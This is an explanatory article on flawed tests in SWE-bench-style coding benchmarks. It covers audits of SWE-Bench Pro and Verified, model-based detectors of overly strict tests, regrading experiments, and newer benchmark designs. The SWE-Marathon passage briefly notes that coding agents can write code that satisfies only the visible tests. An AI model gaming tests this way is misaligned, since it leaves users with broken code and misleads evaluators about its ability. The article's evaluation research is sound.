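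### The retraction and Scale AI's silence

OpenAI retracted its recommendation in the same post that reported the audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8, 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name a replacement this time. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models.

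Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, as it did with Verified. Separate scores for the broken and sound tasks would remove much of the uncertainty about the 80.3%.

Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index, and the rankings changed immediately. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Pro's defects may have contributed to that low score, but DeepSWE has different tasks as well as different tests, so the new rankings don't show how much the defects mattered.

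Scale AI does not seem to have replied publicly to the audit. Scale Labs' leaderboard page doesn't mention it and presents the human checks of the prompts and tests as a strength of the benchmark. One commenter on Gabor's post, who had audited the entire public set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, said a report to the project's code repository had gone unanswered.

On February 9, months before OpenAI's audit, Scale AI announced on the *SWE-Bench Pro* repository page that it had removed some tests. A few had been included by mistake, and others were out of date, such as tests that required the year to be 2025, which no patch could pass honestly after that year ended. Engineers made more substantial repairs in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the 2026 revision, where they corrected many of the instructions.

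## Can language models find and repair bad tests?

Language models can find most of the plainly unfair tests in SWE-bench-style benchmarks and can often rewrite them so other correct fixes pass. They are also far cheaper than experts. Oliva and colleagues estimate that labeling 1,000 tasks by hand costs about $100,000, while their own tool, SPICE, does it for about $5. But different tools flag very different sets of tasks, and we don't know how accurate any of them is on doubtful cases, where people also disagree.

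### Why strict tests are harder to prove than weak ones

Running a patch once can expose a weak test. If the patch passes the benchmark's tests but crashes on an input that the issue text covers, the patch is wrong and the tests missed it.

The only evidence an overly strict test produces is failed patches, and a failure alone doesn't show whether the patch or the test is at fault. To blame the test, an auditor has to show that the patch is correct. Running more tests can't prove this, since a patch that passes a hundred tests may fail the next one. The auditor has to compare the patch with an informal description of the problem and decide which unspecified details a developer could have worked out.

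Aggarwal and Hu add that few tasks have reliable labels, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector works. They also say that a loosened test may let wrong patches through.

### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Aggarwal and Hu built a detector for this one defect. They call the distance between what the agent is told and what the tests require the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. Language models rate this gap from 1 to 4, based on whether every correct fix a competent developer might write would pass the tests.

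| Score | What the evaluation tests check | Example from the instructions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behavior the issue describes, or its own example | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that a cleared queue is empty | Fine |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard exception type | A rounding bug affects 2.5, and the test also tries −2.5 | Fine |
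| 3 | Visible behavior, but only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message | Overly strict |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as a private function or an invented name | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private helper and expects a question mark | Overly strict |

The most demanding check determines the score, so one unfair requirement is enough for a 3 or 4. The model must give that score even if it predicts that most developers would choose what the test requires. This standard is strict, which matters when comparing the results with those of other auditors.

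Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate each task separately, and a task is flagged only if both give it at least a 3. The models read the issue text and the tests, plus the added requirements and interface for tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. They don't see the repository or the reference fix. Aggarwal and Hu left out the fix so that the models wouldn't treat it as the standard for other solutions. In a trial on 138 tasks, adding the fix changed five flags, while rerunning the models changed six.

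To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks with known answers. They collected 344 from existing evidence:

- 112 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified. All three annotators said the tests might reject valid fixes, but found the issue clear and reported no other major problem.
- 75 Pro tasks whose overly strict tests another project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, later repaired. The judges rated the original versions.
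- 157 Verified tasks that served as examples of fair tests. All three annotators had accepted the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved each task, with patches that differed from one another.

They wrote the instructions using 138 of these tasks, then ran the judges once on the other 206. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 bad tasks (89%) and four of the 94 good ones (4%). They caught 97% of the bad tasks from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from Pro. Pro's prompts specify many names and messages, so an unfair requirement is easier to miss among the fair ones.

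Requiring GPT-6.1 Sol to agree with Claude made no difference on these 206 tasks. The pair flags a task only when both models flag it, and it flagged exactly as many tasks as Claude did alone, so GPT-6.1 Sol must have flagged every task that Claude flagged. By itself, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 18% of the good tasks, while Claude flagged 4%.

### How many tests are too strict?

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in Pro (35%). Rating all the tasks in the study, including those with known answers, cost $94.

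We can correct these figures with the same formula that converts a reported pass rate into a true one. On Verified, the misses and false flags nearly cancel, so the estimate is still about 22%. On Pro, the estimate depends on how often the judges wrongly flag a good task, which Aggarwal and Hu couldn't measure because they had no Pro tasks with tests known to be fair. If the judges wrongly flagged 4% of good tasks, as they did on Verified, about 42% of Pro's tasks would have overly strict tests, compared with about 32% if they wrongly flagged 15%.

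Even 32% is high, given that OpenAI judged 27% and 34% of the tasks broken for any reason, including weak tests, in its two reviews of Pro. The judges may be harsher than OpenAI's reviewers, or they may have found unfair tests among the 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter did not flag. OpenAI's unpublished task labels would show which explanation is right.

Agents do much worse on the flagged tasks. On average, the top 30 submissions to Verified solved 31% of them, compared with 88% of the others. Some of this gap comes from difficulty, since the judges flagged 58% of the tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour, but only 13% of those expected to take under 15 minutes. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because even among the quickest tasks, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

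This still doesn't show that the failed patches were correct. The judges might be detecting something else that makes a task hard, such as a vague issue. To find out, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded the old patches.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

The experiment needed no new agent runs, because the submitters had already published their patches:

1. Collect failed patches from the top 30 submissions. Keep those that fail at least one evaluation test but no regression test, since a patch that breaks something else has a different problem. This gave 2,186 patches for 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.
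2. Have Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests. It sees the issue text, the tests, the reference fix and both judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. It may loosen only what the issue leaves open, and it can decline if it thinks the test is fair.
3. Check the new tests. The unfixed code must still fail at least one evaluation test, the reference fix must pass everything, and the patches that passed the original tests must still pass. If a check fails, Claude sees the output and can try again, up to three attempts in total.
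4. Run the failed patches against the new tests.

The edits are usually small, with a median of 11 changed lines. In django-11790, the login-form task whose original test rejected the string `'255'`, the new test checks for `maxlength="255"` in the HTML sent to the browser. Aggarwal and Hu reran 23 previously failed patches against it, and 22 passed. In django-12308, Claude removed the test case with the dictionary that can't be stored as JSON, and all 20 previously failed patches passed.

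Claude produced acceptable new tests for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined to change the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches that had previously failed, 1,331 (61%) now passed. That percentage counts every patch for the 15 unchanged tasks as a failure. Among the patches that ran against new tests, 72% passed.

More patches will pass a looser test whether or not the original was unfair, so these figures need a comparison. Aggarwal and Hu used as controls 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told Claude that reviewers had found these tests fair, but instructed it to loosen one requirement anyway.

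| | Flagged tasks, with the judges' explanations | Flagged tasks, without the explanations | Control tasks, Claude must loosen a test | Control tasks, Claude may decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 108 | 79 | 79 |
| Tasks with acceptable new tests | 93 | 82 | 76 | 0 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 2,186 | 417 | 417 |
| Share that now pass | 61% | 49% | 29% | 0% |

The 29% comes mostly from five control tasks, which supplied 96 of the 120 patches that newly passed. On the other 74 control tasks, only 8% of the patches that had failed now passed. Aggarwal and Hu read two to four of the newly passing patches for each of the five tasks. In four of the tasks, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered, so the original tests had been right to reject them.

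The difference between 61% and 29% is therefore good evidence that many flagged tests reject correct work. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 14 to 50 points, because all the patches for a task depend on the same new test. Two other results support this conclusion. Among tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, 73% of the rerun patches passed on flagged tasks, compared with none of 30 on control tasks. Larger edits also didn't let more patches through, whereas we would expect them to if Claude had simply removed the tests' checks. After edits of up to five lines, 77% of patches passed, compared with 66% after edits of 16 or more.

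### Why the gain of 33 to 60 tasks is an upper bound

If every newly passing patch counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. In the forced control, the gain was only two to six tasks.

The true gain on these patches is probably smaller, because passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is correct. The original test for pylint-4661 required the cache directory. The new test accepts any absolute path that includes the name pylint, except the old folder or a path directly inside the home directory. All 30 submissions pass it, and at least one deserves to, because it uses the folder named in the issue. But a patch that put the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, even though nothing in the issue supports that location.

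The automatic checks wouldn't catch every new test that is too loose. They reject a test if the reference fix fails it or the unfixed code passes it, but a test can clear both checks and still accept a wrong patch. Running each new test against deliberately wrong patches, like those SWE-ABS generates, would catch some of these loose tests.

The bound applies only to the patches that Aggarwal and Hu regraded. Overly strict tests that the judges missed could be lowering scores further, and weak tests elsewhere in the benchmark raise them, so the new totals are not corrected scores. An agent's rank can also depend on which defect is repaired. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth when SWE-ABS added stricter tests, but it rises from third to first with the looser tests.

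The gains also differ enough between submissions to change the ranking. A submission that uses GPT-5.2 gains 60 tasks and climbs from 23rd to 14th, while JoyCode gains 33 and falls from 14th to 24th. Of the 30 submissions, 28 change rank. Some of these changes may have happened because a submission got lucky with a few lenient new tests.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) used automated checks and a language-model judge to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The repaired tasks became Terminal-Bench 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.96 between the old and new rankings.

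### How other auditors work

Aggarwal and Hu's judges look for one defect and read very little. Three other auditors look for more kinds of defect, and most also read more. Oliva and colleagues built SPICE after their own attempt at manual labeling went badly. Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, the agent behind the re-ranking of Verified's top submissions. Tu, Wang and colleagues introduced BenchGuard in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) and tested it on scientific tasks.

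| Auditor | What it reads | What it flags | How its builders checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-Test Coverage Gap | Issue text and tests | Tests that reject reasonable correct fixes | 206 tasks with known answers, then 2,186 regraded patches |
| SPICE | Issue text alone for clarity. For tests, also the reference fix and a map of the repository | Vague issues, and tests that OpenAI's annotators would have rated 2 or 3 | Annotators' majority ratings on 110 tasks, then a manual review |
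| Auto Benchmark Audit | The task's files and, in one mode, records of agents' attempts | Defects in the instructions, the environment or the grading | Repairs by a benchmark's maintainers, lists of known defects and a manual review |
| BenchGuard | Instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment, sometimes with agents' programs | Contradictions and gaps among these parts | Defects confirmed by a benchmark's authors, and experts' corrections to another benchmark |

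A fourth project, Task Verification Bench, measures how well such auditors work.

#### SPICE

SPICE imitates OpenAI's 2024 annotators. It rates each issue and each set of tests three times and takes the majority verdict. Oliva and colleagues based its instructions for rating issues on the reasons the annotators gave for their ratings. To rate the tests, SPICE uses Aider's coding assistant, which summarizes the repository and reads the files changed by the reference fix and the tests.

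SPICE's verdicts matched the annotators' majority view for 87.3% of issues but only 68.5% of tests. Oliva and colleagues reviewed a sample of its labels and agreed with 93.5% of the issue labels and 60% of the test labels. SPICE tended to reject simple tests that were valid. When a verdict about tests was wrong, the explanations from the three runs were usually inconsistent, which is a useful warning sign.

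Annotators accepted most issues, so a tool that approved every issue would also score well, which makes the 87.3% less impressive than it looks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a harder trial, with newer models, that separately measured how many bad tasks each tool caught and how many good ones it discarded. SPICE discarded between 8% and 48% of the tasks with good tests, depending on the model and the programming language.

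General coding agents, by contrast, missed most of the bad tests when Codex and Claude Code were tried on exploring each repository and judging the tests. With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code flagged none of the 165 Python tasks, although 56 had bad tests.

Reading the repository can mislead an auditor. The tests for django-15869 require an exact deprecation warning. Codex and Claude Code found other Django tests that check exact warnings and concluded that this was the project's convention. They were right, but the convention doesn't help an agent guess the warning's wording. Aggarwal and Hu's judges never see the repository, so they can't make this mistake, but they can miss conventions that do determine a missing detail.

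*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* also introduces ExLabel, a tool that extracts general lessons from past human labels and looks up the relevant ones for each new task. One lesson is that tests shouldn't reject reasonable alternative implementations, and ExLabel used it to judge django-15869 correctly. ExLabel beat the other tools overall, though it did much worse on other languages than on Python. The trial probably overstates how well it works, because its builders removed 148 tasks over exact error messages, and some of those tasks had fair tests. A tool that flags every exact message would not lose marks for wrongly flagging them.

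#### Auto Benchmark Audit

Auto Benchmark Audit is meant to work on any benchmark with checkable answers. One agent downloads a benchmark and sorts its files into a standard form. A second agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, inspects each task and rates any defect as minor or major. Wang and colleagues ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major defects in 25.7% of them.

On SWE-bench Verified, Auto Benchmark Audit found major problems in only 21 tasks and minor ones in 36 when it was given the task files alone. That is at most 57 tasks, about half as many as Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged for overly strict tests alone. The difference is probably due largely to the standards used. Auto Benchmark Audit's standard is whether *most* of five hypothetical experienced developers could reliably write something the tests accept. Aggarwal and Hu's is whether *every* reasonable fix would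 pass. If four of the five developers would return the value a test expects and the fifth would reasonably return a different one, the test meets the first standard but not the second.

Either standard can be right, depending on how the benchmark is used. A test that rejects solutions from one in five good developers is tolerable in a benchmark used only for rough comparisons between weak agents. The same test is too unreliable when the best agents already solve 80% of the tasks, because a few such rejections could decide how those agents rank.

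When Auto Benchmark Audit also read agents' attempts, the share of tasks it flagged as having major problems rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. This fits OpenAI's experience that a flaw is easier to see in a strong agent's failed patch. Reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 major findings of this kind on Verified, but they started from the tool's own findings, so their check couldn't show what the tool had missed.

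The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had prepared repairs for 21 separate problems without seeing Auto Benchmark Audit's results. The tool found 14 of these problems exactly and three in part. It missed the other four, although it had both the task files and records of agents' attempts.

#### BenchGuard

BenchGuard compares the parts of a task with each other. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming problems, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads another. Another task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script looks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Each part looks reasonable alone, which may be why several rounds of human review missed the mismatches.

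The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 such defects. BenchGuard had found all 12, so this count doesn't show how many defects it misses. BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a fairer test because experts had independently corrected 24 problems in a set of 50 tasks. The best single model found 13 of them (54.2%), and five models together found 20 (83.3%). The whole audit cost under $15.

The five models also reported 383 findings for those 50 tasks, including many duplicates, and most were not on the experts' list. Some of these were still real problems. In one task, all five models pointed out that the reference solution silently drops two samples, which the experts hadn't flagged. Tu and colleagues recommend BenchGuard as an aid to human reviewers. They left benchmarks built from GitHub issues to future work, so BenchGuard's results may not carry over to SWE-bench.

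*AgentSuite* describes a similar tool for agent benchmarks. The tool combines fixed rules with a model's review of how a task's parts connect. Benchmark builders have also started to screen tasks before release. For example, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a large task collection whose automatic filters were tuned against human-verified data.

### Finding a bad task without finding the defect

An auditor can flag a defective task for the wrong reason. Suppose a test requires a function name that the issue doesn't state, but the auditor complains that the issue lacks steps to reproduce the bug. This counts as a success if auditors are scored only on which tasks they flag. But a maintainer who followed the advice would add the steps and leave the unfair test in place.

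*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jongwon Park, measures how much detection rates fall when an auditor must identify a defect's cause instead of just flagging the task. Park's Task Verification Bench gives the auditor original tasks whose defects the benchmark builders acknowledged when they released corrected versions. Counting any flag as a detection overstated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points. When it had to identify the correct cause, GPT-5.4 running in Codex found 35% to 60% of the defects in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

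Aggarwal and Hu's 89% also counts a flag as correct even if the judges gave the wrong reason for it. The figure is unlikely to be inflated by close to 54 points, because their judges look for only one defect, which all the bad tasks have. But the judges could have objected to the wrong requirement in some of those tasks. The regrading is a partial check on this for Verified. On 86 of the 93 flagged tasks with new tests, at least one patch that had failed passed after Claude used the judges' explanations to loosen the requirements it considered unfair.

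Park also found that giving an auditor more tools can backfire. When GPT-5.4 could run the grading program, it tended to attribute failures to its own code instead of the benchmark, while Gemini mostly didn't. Models were more useful for defects in a task's text than for faults in the setup that runs the tests. Those faults still needed human expertise.

### Borderline tasks and shared judgment

The reported accuracies mostly come from cases where people already agree. Aggarwal and Hu chose SWE-bench tasks where all three annotators gave the same verdict, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* keeps only unanimous labels. Task Verification Bench relies on defects that builders have admitted. SPICE's trial included disputed tasks, and there its verdicts on tests matched the majority only 68.5% of the time, although it used older models.

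The two judges in Aggarwal and Hu's study disagreed about 87 of the 500 tasks in Verified. If all 87 have overly strict tests, the share of such tasks in the benchmark rises from 23% to 41%. We can't tell from the regrading whether they do, because Aggarwal and Hu used these tasks to develop the instructions for loosening tests and left them out of the results. The comparison between 61% and 29% is therefore between tasks whose tests both judges considered overly strict and tasks whose tests neither did.

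Different auditors also don't agree enough to settle the matter. Of the 644 tasks that both SPICE and *PAIChecker* examined, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, but they had only 78 in common. About 62 would have matched by chance. The two look for different defects, so the low overlap doesn't make either one wrong, but a flag from one is weak evidence that the other would flag the same task. Aggarwal and Hu didn't run any of the other auditors on their tasks.

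Another weakness is that Aggarwal and Hu used one model for several jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of their two judges and effectively decided every flag on the held-out tasks. It also loosened the tests, usually after reading its own explanation of what was wrong with them. When Aggarwal and Hu withheld the explanations, Claude still loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and for none of the 79 control tasks. They acknowledge that this result partly repeats the model's earlier verdict.

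Running the patches adds some independent evidence, since Claude never saw them and couldn't tailor the new tests to them. But Claude decided which requirements to remove. If it wrongly treats a requirement as optional, it will flag the test, delete the requirement and let incomplete patches pass, and every automatic check will still succeed. Having a different model loosen the tests would make this error less likely. Developers who know the projects could also review a random sample of the 1,331 patches that newly passed to estimate directly how many are correct.

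## What do newer benchmarks do differently?

Companies have often been quoting a benchmark's scores for months by the time auditors repair it. Several benchmarks from 2026 try to prevent the defects instead. Some make the instructions and tests match before release, and others change how they grade.

### Writing the instructions from the tests

SWE-Bench Pro gives agents many of the names its tests use, along with much of the developers' design. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the smallest addition to the prompt that would still be fair. Its method, DefUse, collects the names introduced by the reference fix and its tests, and keeps only those that one defines and the other uses. This leaves out the names of internal helper functions, which an agent can choose freely.

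For each name it keeps, the prompt gives roughly the information in the line of code that declares it. In a Pro task for Ansible, a tool for automating server administration, the hint is the function `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)` and the new file it belongs in. A full hint in Pro's style is 13 times as long and also includes the shell command to run, the language settings to prefer and the exception to raise.

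On 131 Pro tasks, DefUse disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for a selection modeled on Pro's. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks with DefUse's names and 92 to 95 with three broader selections. The model had only one attempt per task, so the gap could easily be chance, and most of the extra names seem to have been unnecessary.

In 66 of the 131 tasks, the fix and the tests shared at least one new name. The share for all of Pro may be lower, because the researchers kept only tasks where two other methods had found names to disclose.

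DefUse supplies only names, so it would give an agent pylint's `get_annotation` but not the text of scikit-learn's warning or the `"0-0-0"` that Django's date test requires. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, covers more. An AI agent reads the fix and the tests, then writes a description of the required behavior and a separate "contract" listing names, signatures, constants and error messages. A scan checks for identifiers that appear in the tests but in neither document, and people check the selected tasks by hand.

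A scan for names can't determine whether a developer would understand the text. In the revision of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer implement each edited instruction without seeing the original task or the reference fix. They kept the edit only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This avoids a weakness of OpenAI's 2024 screening, in which annotators read the developers' solution before judging whether the issue text was clear. But one engineer's success doesn't prove that code based on every sensible reading of the instruction would pass.

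Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flagged problems, and the project discarded 89 of the 200 flagged tasks. The engineers generally set a task aside if the problem was in its tests or grading setup.

Some benchmark builders repair flawed tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), which covers less common programming languages, loosened a test that required text to be normalized the same way as in the reference fix, and three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 pass the new version. In another task, the tests covered only some of the relevant error types and accepted an incomplete patch, which the expanded tests reject. The researchers graded the same patches before and after each repair, so any change in verdict must come from the tests rather than from a new attempt.

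### BOBA's checks on 5,600 specifications

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used models for the blind check. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, and an agent has to build each request on the code it wrote for the earlier ones. They prepared the 5,600 specifications in five steps:

1. A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, writes the specification from the developers' tests, with commit messages and issue text as aids.
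2. Claude Opus 4.8 attempts the request from the developers' code without seeing the tests, and GPT-5.6 attempts the ones that Claude fails. Together they solve 78% of the specifications in the final benchmark.
3. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 examine the remaining specifications for behavior that the tests require and the text omits. The builders either rewrite these specifications or keep them as hard but fair.
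4. Models from three companies compare every specification with its tests, and the text changes until all three accept the same wording.
5. The developers' own patches have to pass all the hidden tests at every point in the chain.

The blind attempts are probably the strongest of these checks, but a model can also pass if it has memorized the developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. For the 22% of specifications that neither model solved, the evidence of fairness comes mostly from the models' judgments. No person has reviewed the specifications yet, and the models may miss the same flaws, much as the 2024 annotators all tolerated exact error messages.

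A small error rate matters more in a chain of requests, because an agent completes the chain only if every hidden test passes at the end. If 1% of requests were impossible and fell at random, about 18% of chains would be impossible. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models in the study, completed 83.9% of the chains at least once in eight attempts, so at most 16.1% can be impossible. By the same calculation, fewer than one request in 100 is impossible. That rate is low, but it could still account for many of the chains that Claude never finished.

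The models that helped build the benchmark are also among those it tests, which could give them an advantage. There is no obvious sign of this, since one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, came last.

Benchmark builders also check that their tests run reliably. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), another benchmark of successive changes, runs each stage three times to filter out tests that fail at random. Repeated runs don't filter out unfair tests, because a test that requires an unstated name fails correct work every time.

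### Letting the agent find the requirement

A benchmark can also leave a requirement out of the prompt, as long as the agent has a way to discover it. The construction rules for *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests the logic of computer games, require the builder to list every constant, rule and timing detail that a test depends on, then look for independent evidence of each one. If the project's code contains that evidence, the builder leaves the requirement out of the prompt and records where the evidence is.

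This rule would exclude a test that requires `get_annotation`, which appeared nowhere in the agent's copy of pylint, but allow a test for an exception that all the neighboring functions raise. The builder still has to check that the evidence points to the right answer. In django-11790, the existing `CharField` code suggests the string `'255'`, but the test requires the integer.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, provides much better evidence. It gives the agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, plus the documentation, and asks it to write a new program that behaves the same way. If the documentation doesn't settle a case, the agent can run the original program to see what it does. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which describes the company's own set of 50 similar tasks, reports that four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to do this. Vetto uses AI agents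 to judge and repair the tests, and people decide the ambiguous cases.

The agent still has to think of the right inputs to try, but it doesn't have to guess the correct output. This only works if a finished program already exists, and someone fixing a bug usually has no correct version to consult.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, usually lets agents run some tests as they work and keeps stricter ones hidden for the final score. The paper argues that hiding all the tests may require over-specific instructions, because agents would lack the feedback engineers normally get. With visible tests, an agent that chose the wrong function name could see the import error and correct it. But an agent can also write code that satisfies only the visible tests, so the hidden ones have to be thorough.

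### Writing new tests for each solution

Senior SWE-Bench keeps its prompts short and changes the tests to suit the agent's code. Snorkel AI built it with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It has 100 tasks from 12 projects, half of them private to make memorization harder. An example prompt on Snorkel AI's website is 639 characters long, about a tenth the length of the Open Library prompt in SWE-Bench Pro, and includes no names from the code.

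An ordinary test can't easily grade such an open-ended request, because it usually has to call the new code by name. For these tasks, Senior SWE-Bench uses a *validation agent*, an AI agent that follows recipes from human experts to write tests that fit each submission. The submission can use any sensible function name, and the agent tests what the function does. A submission has to pass both the agent's tests and some fixed tests.

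However, the tests that the validation agent writes for each submission also need checking. Builders normally check a new test by running it on the developers' reference fix, but a test written for one submission's functions may not run on that fix. The validation agent could test for something the request doesn't require. It could also adopt the submission's mistaken idea of the right answer and write a test that confirms it. And since the tests vary between submissions, one coding agent could outscore another because its tests were easier.

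Cuadron and Gupta's results show that an unaided model would be a poor judge. They gave ten models pairs of solutions to the same request, one correct and one wrong according to the hidden tests. The models judged individual solutions correctly only 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, while strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Those reviewers didn't have an expert's recipe for the task, so the validation agent may well do much better. To find out, its builders could run it several times on patches that people have already judged, including correct ones with unusual designs. That would show its error rates and how often its verdict on the same patch changes between runs.

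### Grading more than the fix

*SWE-Gate* scores whether code fixes the reported problem separately from whether it meets the project's standards. Maintainers often reject code that does fix the problem, as METR's reviewers did, and a single verdict can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. In one example, a contributor to Pydantic, a library for checking data, added a requested feature in a way that would have broken programs relying on a public format. A reviewer suggested a new parameter instead. One test can check the feature while another checks that the old format still works.

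SWE-Gate uses such requirements, which language models extracted from real code reviews. An AI agent then planted a bug in a different project where the same requirement would make sense. Each task comes with two reference patches, one that fixes the bug but breaks the requirement and one that satisfies both. Together they show that fixing the bug isn't enough to meet the requirement and that an agent can meet it. People inspected the final 303 tasks.

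In one task, a data-analysis library has to raise an error for a data type it can't save, with the extra requirement that the error message include the type's name. The test accepts any message that contains `complex128`, so it is much fairer than scikit-learn's test for an exact warning.

Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34.3%) broke the extra requirement, even though the instructions stated it. The share in ordinary work is probably lower, because the builders deliberately chose tasks where a natural fix would break the requirement.

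The same models also tried the tasks without seeing the requirement:

| Model | Fixed the bug, requirement hidden | Fixed the bug, requirement stated | Fixed the bug and met the requirement, hidden | Fixed the bug and met the requirement, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
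| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

Stating the requirement helped all four models meet it, but they fixed fewer bugs. The extra demand may have steered them away from a simpler repair. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Other benchmarks grade how an agent organizes its code. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) tested 23 model setups on 21 C++ tasks. In 64 of the 483 results (13%), the program behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. Structural checks can catch shortcuts that will cause trouble later, but they are too strict if they allow only the structure the benchmark's builder had in mind.

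Senior SWE-Bench also checks quality. A "tasteful solve" has to pass all the tests and meet standards for unnecessary code, adherence to the project's usual practices, and quality compared with an expert's solution. These standards can reverse a ranking. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, Gemini 3.7 Flash passes all the tests in 44.2% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 35.8%, but GLM-5.2 leads in tasteful solves by 17.9% to 14.7%. The page includes both scores, so readers can decide how much the extra standards should count.

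### Replacing tests with proofs

Adding tests never rules out every bug. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) uses this calculation to argue that benchmarks should require mathematical proofs of correctness. Developers choose tests more carefully than that, but they can still overlook a kind of input.

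In a proof-based benchmark, each task has a formal specification that defines exactly which results are correct for every permitted input. The model submits a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid, so a wrong program can't pass just because it works on a set of test inputs.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on two collections of small programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and checkable proofs. On Verina's 189 tasks, 142 of Claude Opus 4.6's programs passed the tests. The model proved 29 of them correct. It could not prove the other 113 either correct or wrong, despite up to 50 attempts at each. GPT-5.1 proved 35 of its 136 test-passing programs correct. On VeriBench, which seems to be harder, each model produced one proof.

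The unproved programs may still be correct. Neither model proved any of them incorrect, and Amrollahi and colleagues think their correctness is more plausible because the tasks are simple. If they are correct, a benchmark that required proofs would have rejected a lot of good code from these models. Newer models can presumably prove far more, but such a benchmark would still measure skill at proofs as well as programming.

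This method would also be much harder to apply to SWE-bench. Each Verina task involves one function, whereas a web framework such as Django interacts with databases, browsers and other people's code. Amrollahi and colleagues formalized six past bugs from SWE-bench projects, and their specifications distinguish the faulty code from the later fix where the project's tests don't. However, the researchers had to write each specification by hand.

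The specification can also be wrong, and a proof guarantees only that the program meets it. If Flipt's developers had formalized their mistaken idea of "is not one of", a correct program would have failed verification and a faulty one would have passed with a valid proof. A specification can be too weak, such as one that requires only that `kernS` not crash, or too strict, such as one that requires Django to return `"0-0-0"`.

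Formal specifications also make grading fairer. The models in this experiment had the specification, which defined exactly what they had to prove. Someone has to decide whether −2.5 rounds to −3 or −2 before the model starts work. But this also removes the part of a developer's job where they turn a vague request into precise requirements.

### How much detail belongs in the prompt?

Benchmark builders disagree about how fully a task should specify its requirements. *Relic* holds that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. Snorkel AI objects to over-specified prompts because senior engineers have to build features without such detailed instructions.

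Suppose a prompt asks for a small version of Git, the program developers use to track changes to their code, without saying that it must never overwrite files outside the project's folder. An experienced developer would probably see the danger anyway, but an auditor might still object that a test for it checks behavior the prompt didn't request. The benchmark's builder could add a sentence about this danger to the prompt, then another about the next, until the task becomes a test of following instructions. The score would then be a poor measure of how an agent handles a normal, incomplete request.

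Tests that check for requirements the issue doesn't state often measure guessing. The `get_annotation` test can't be justified as realistic, because even a very experienced developer would have no way of knowing to choose that name.

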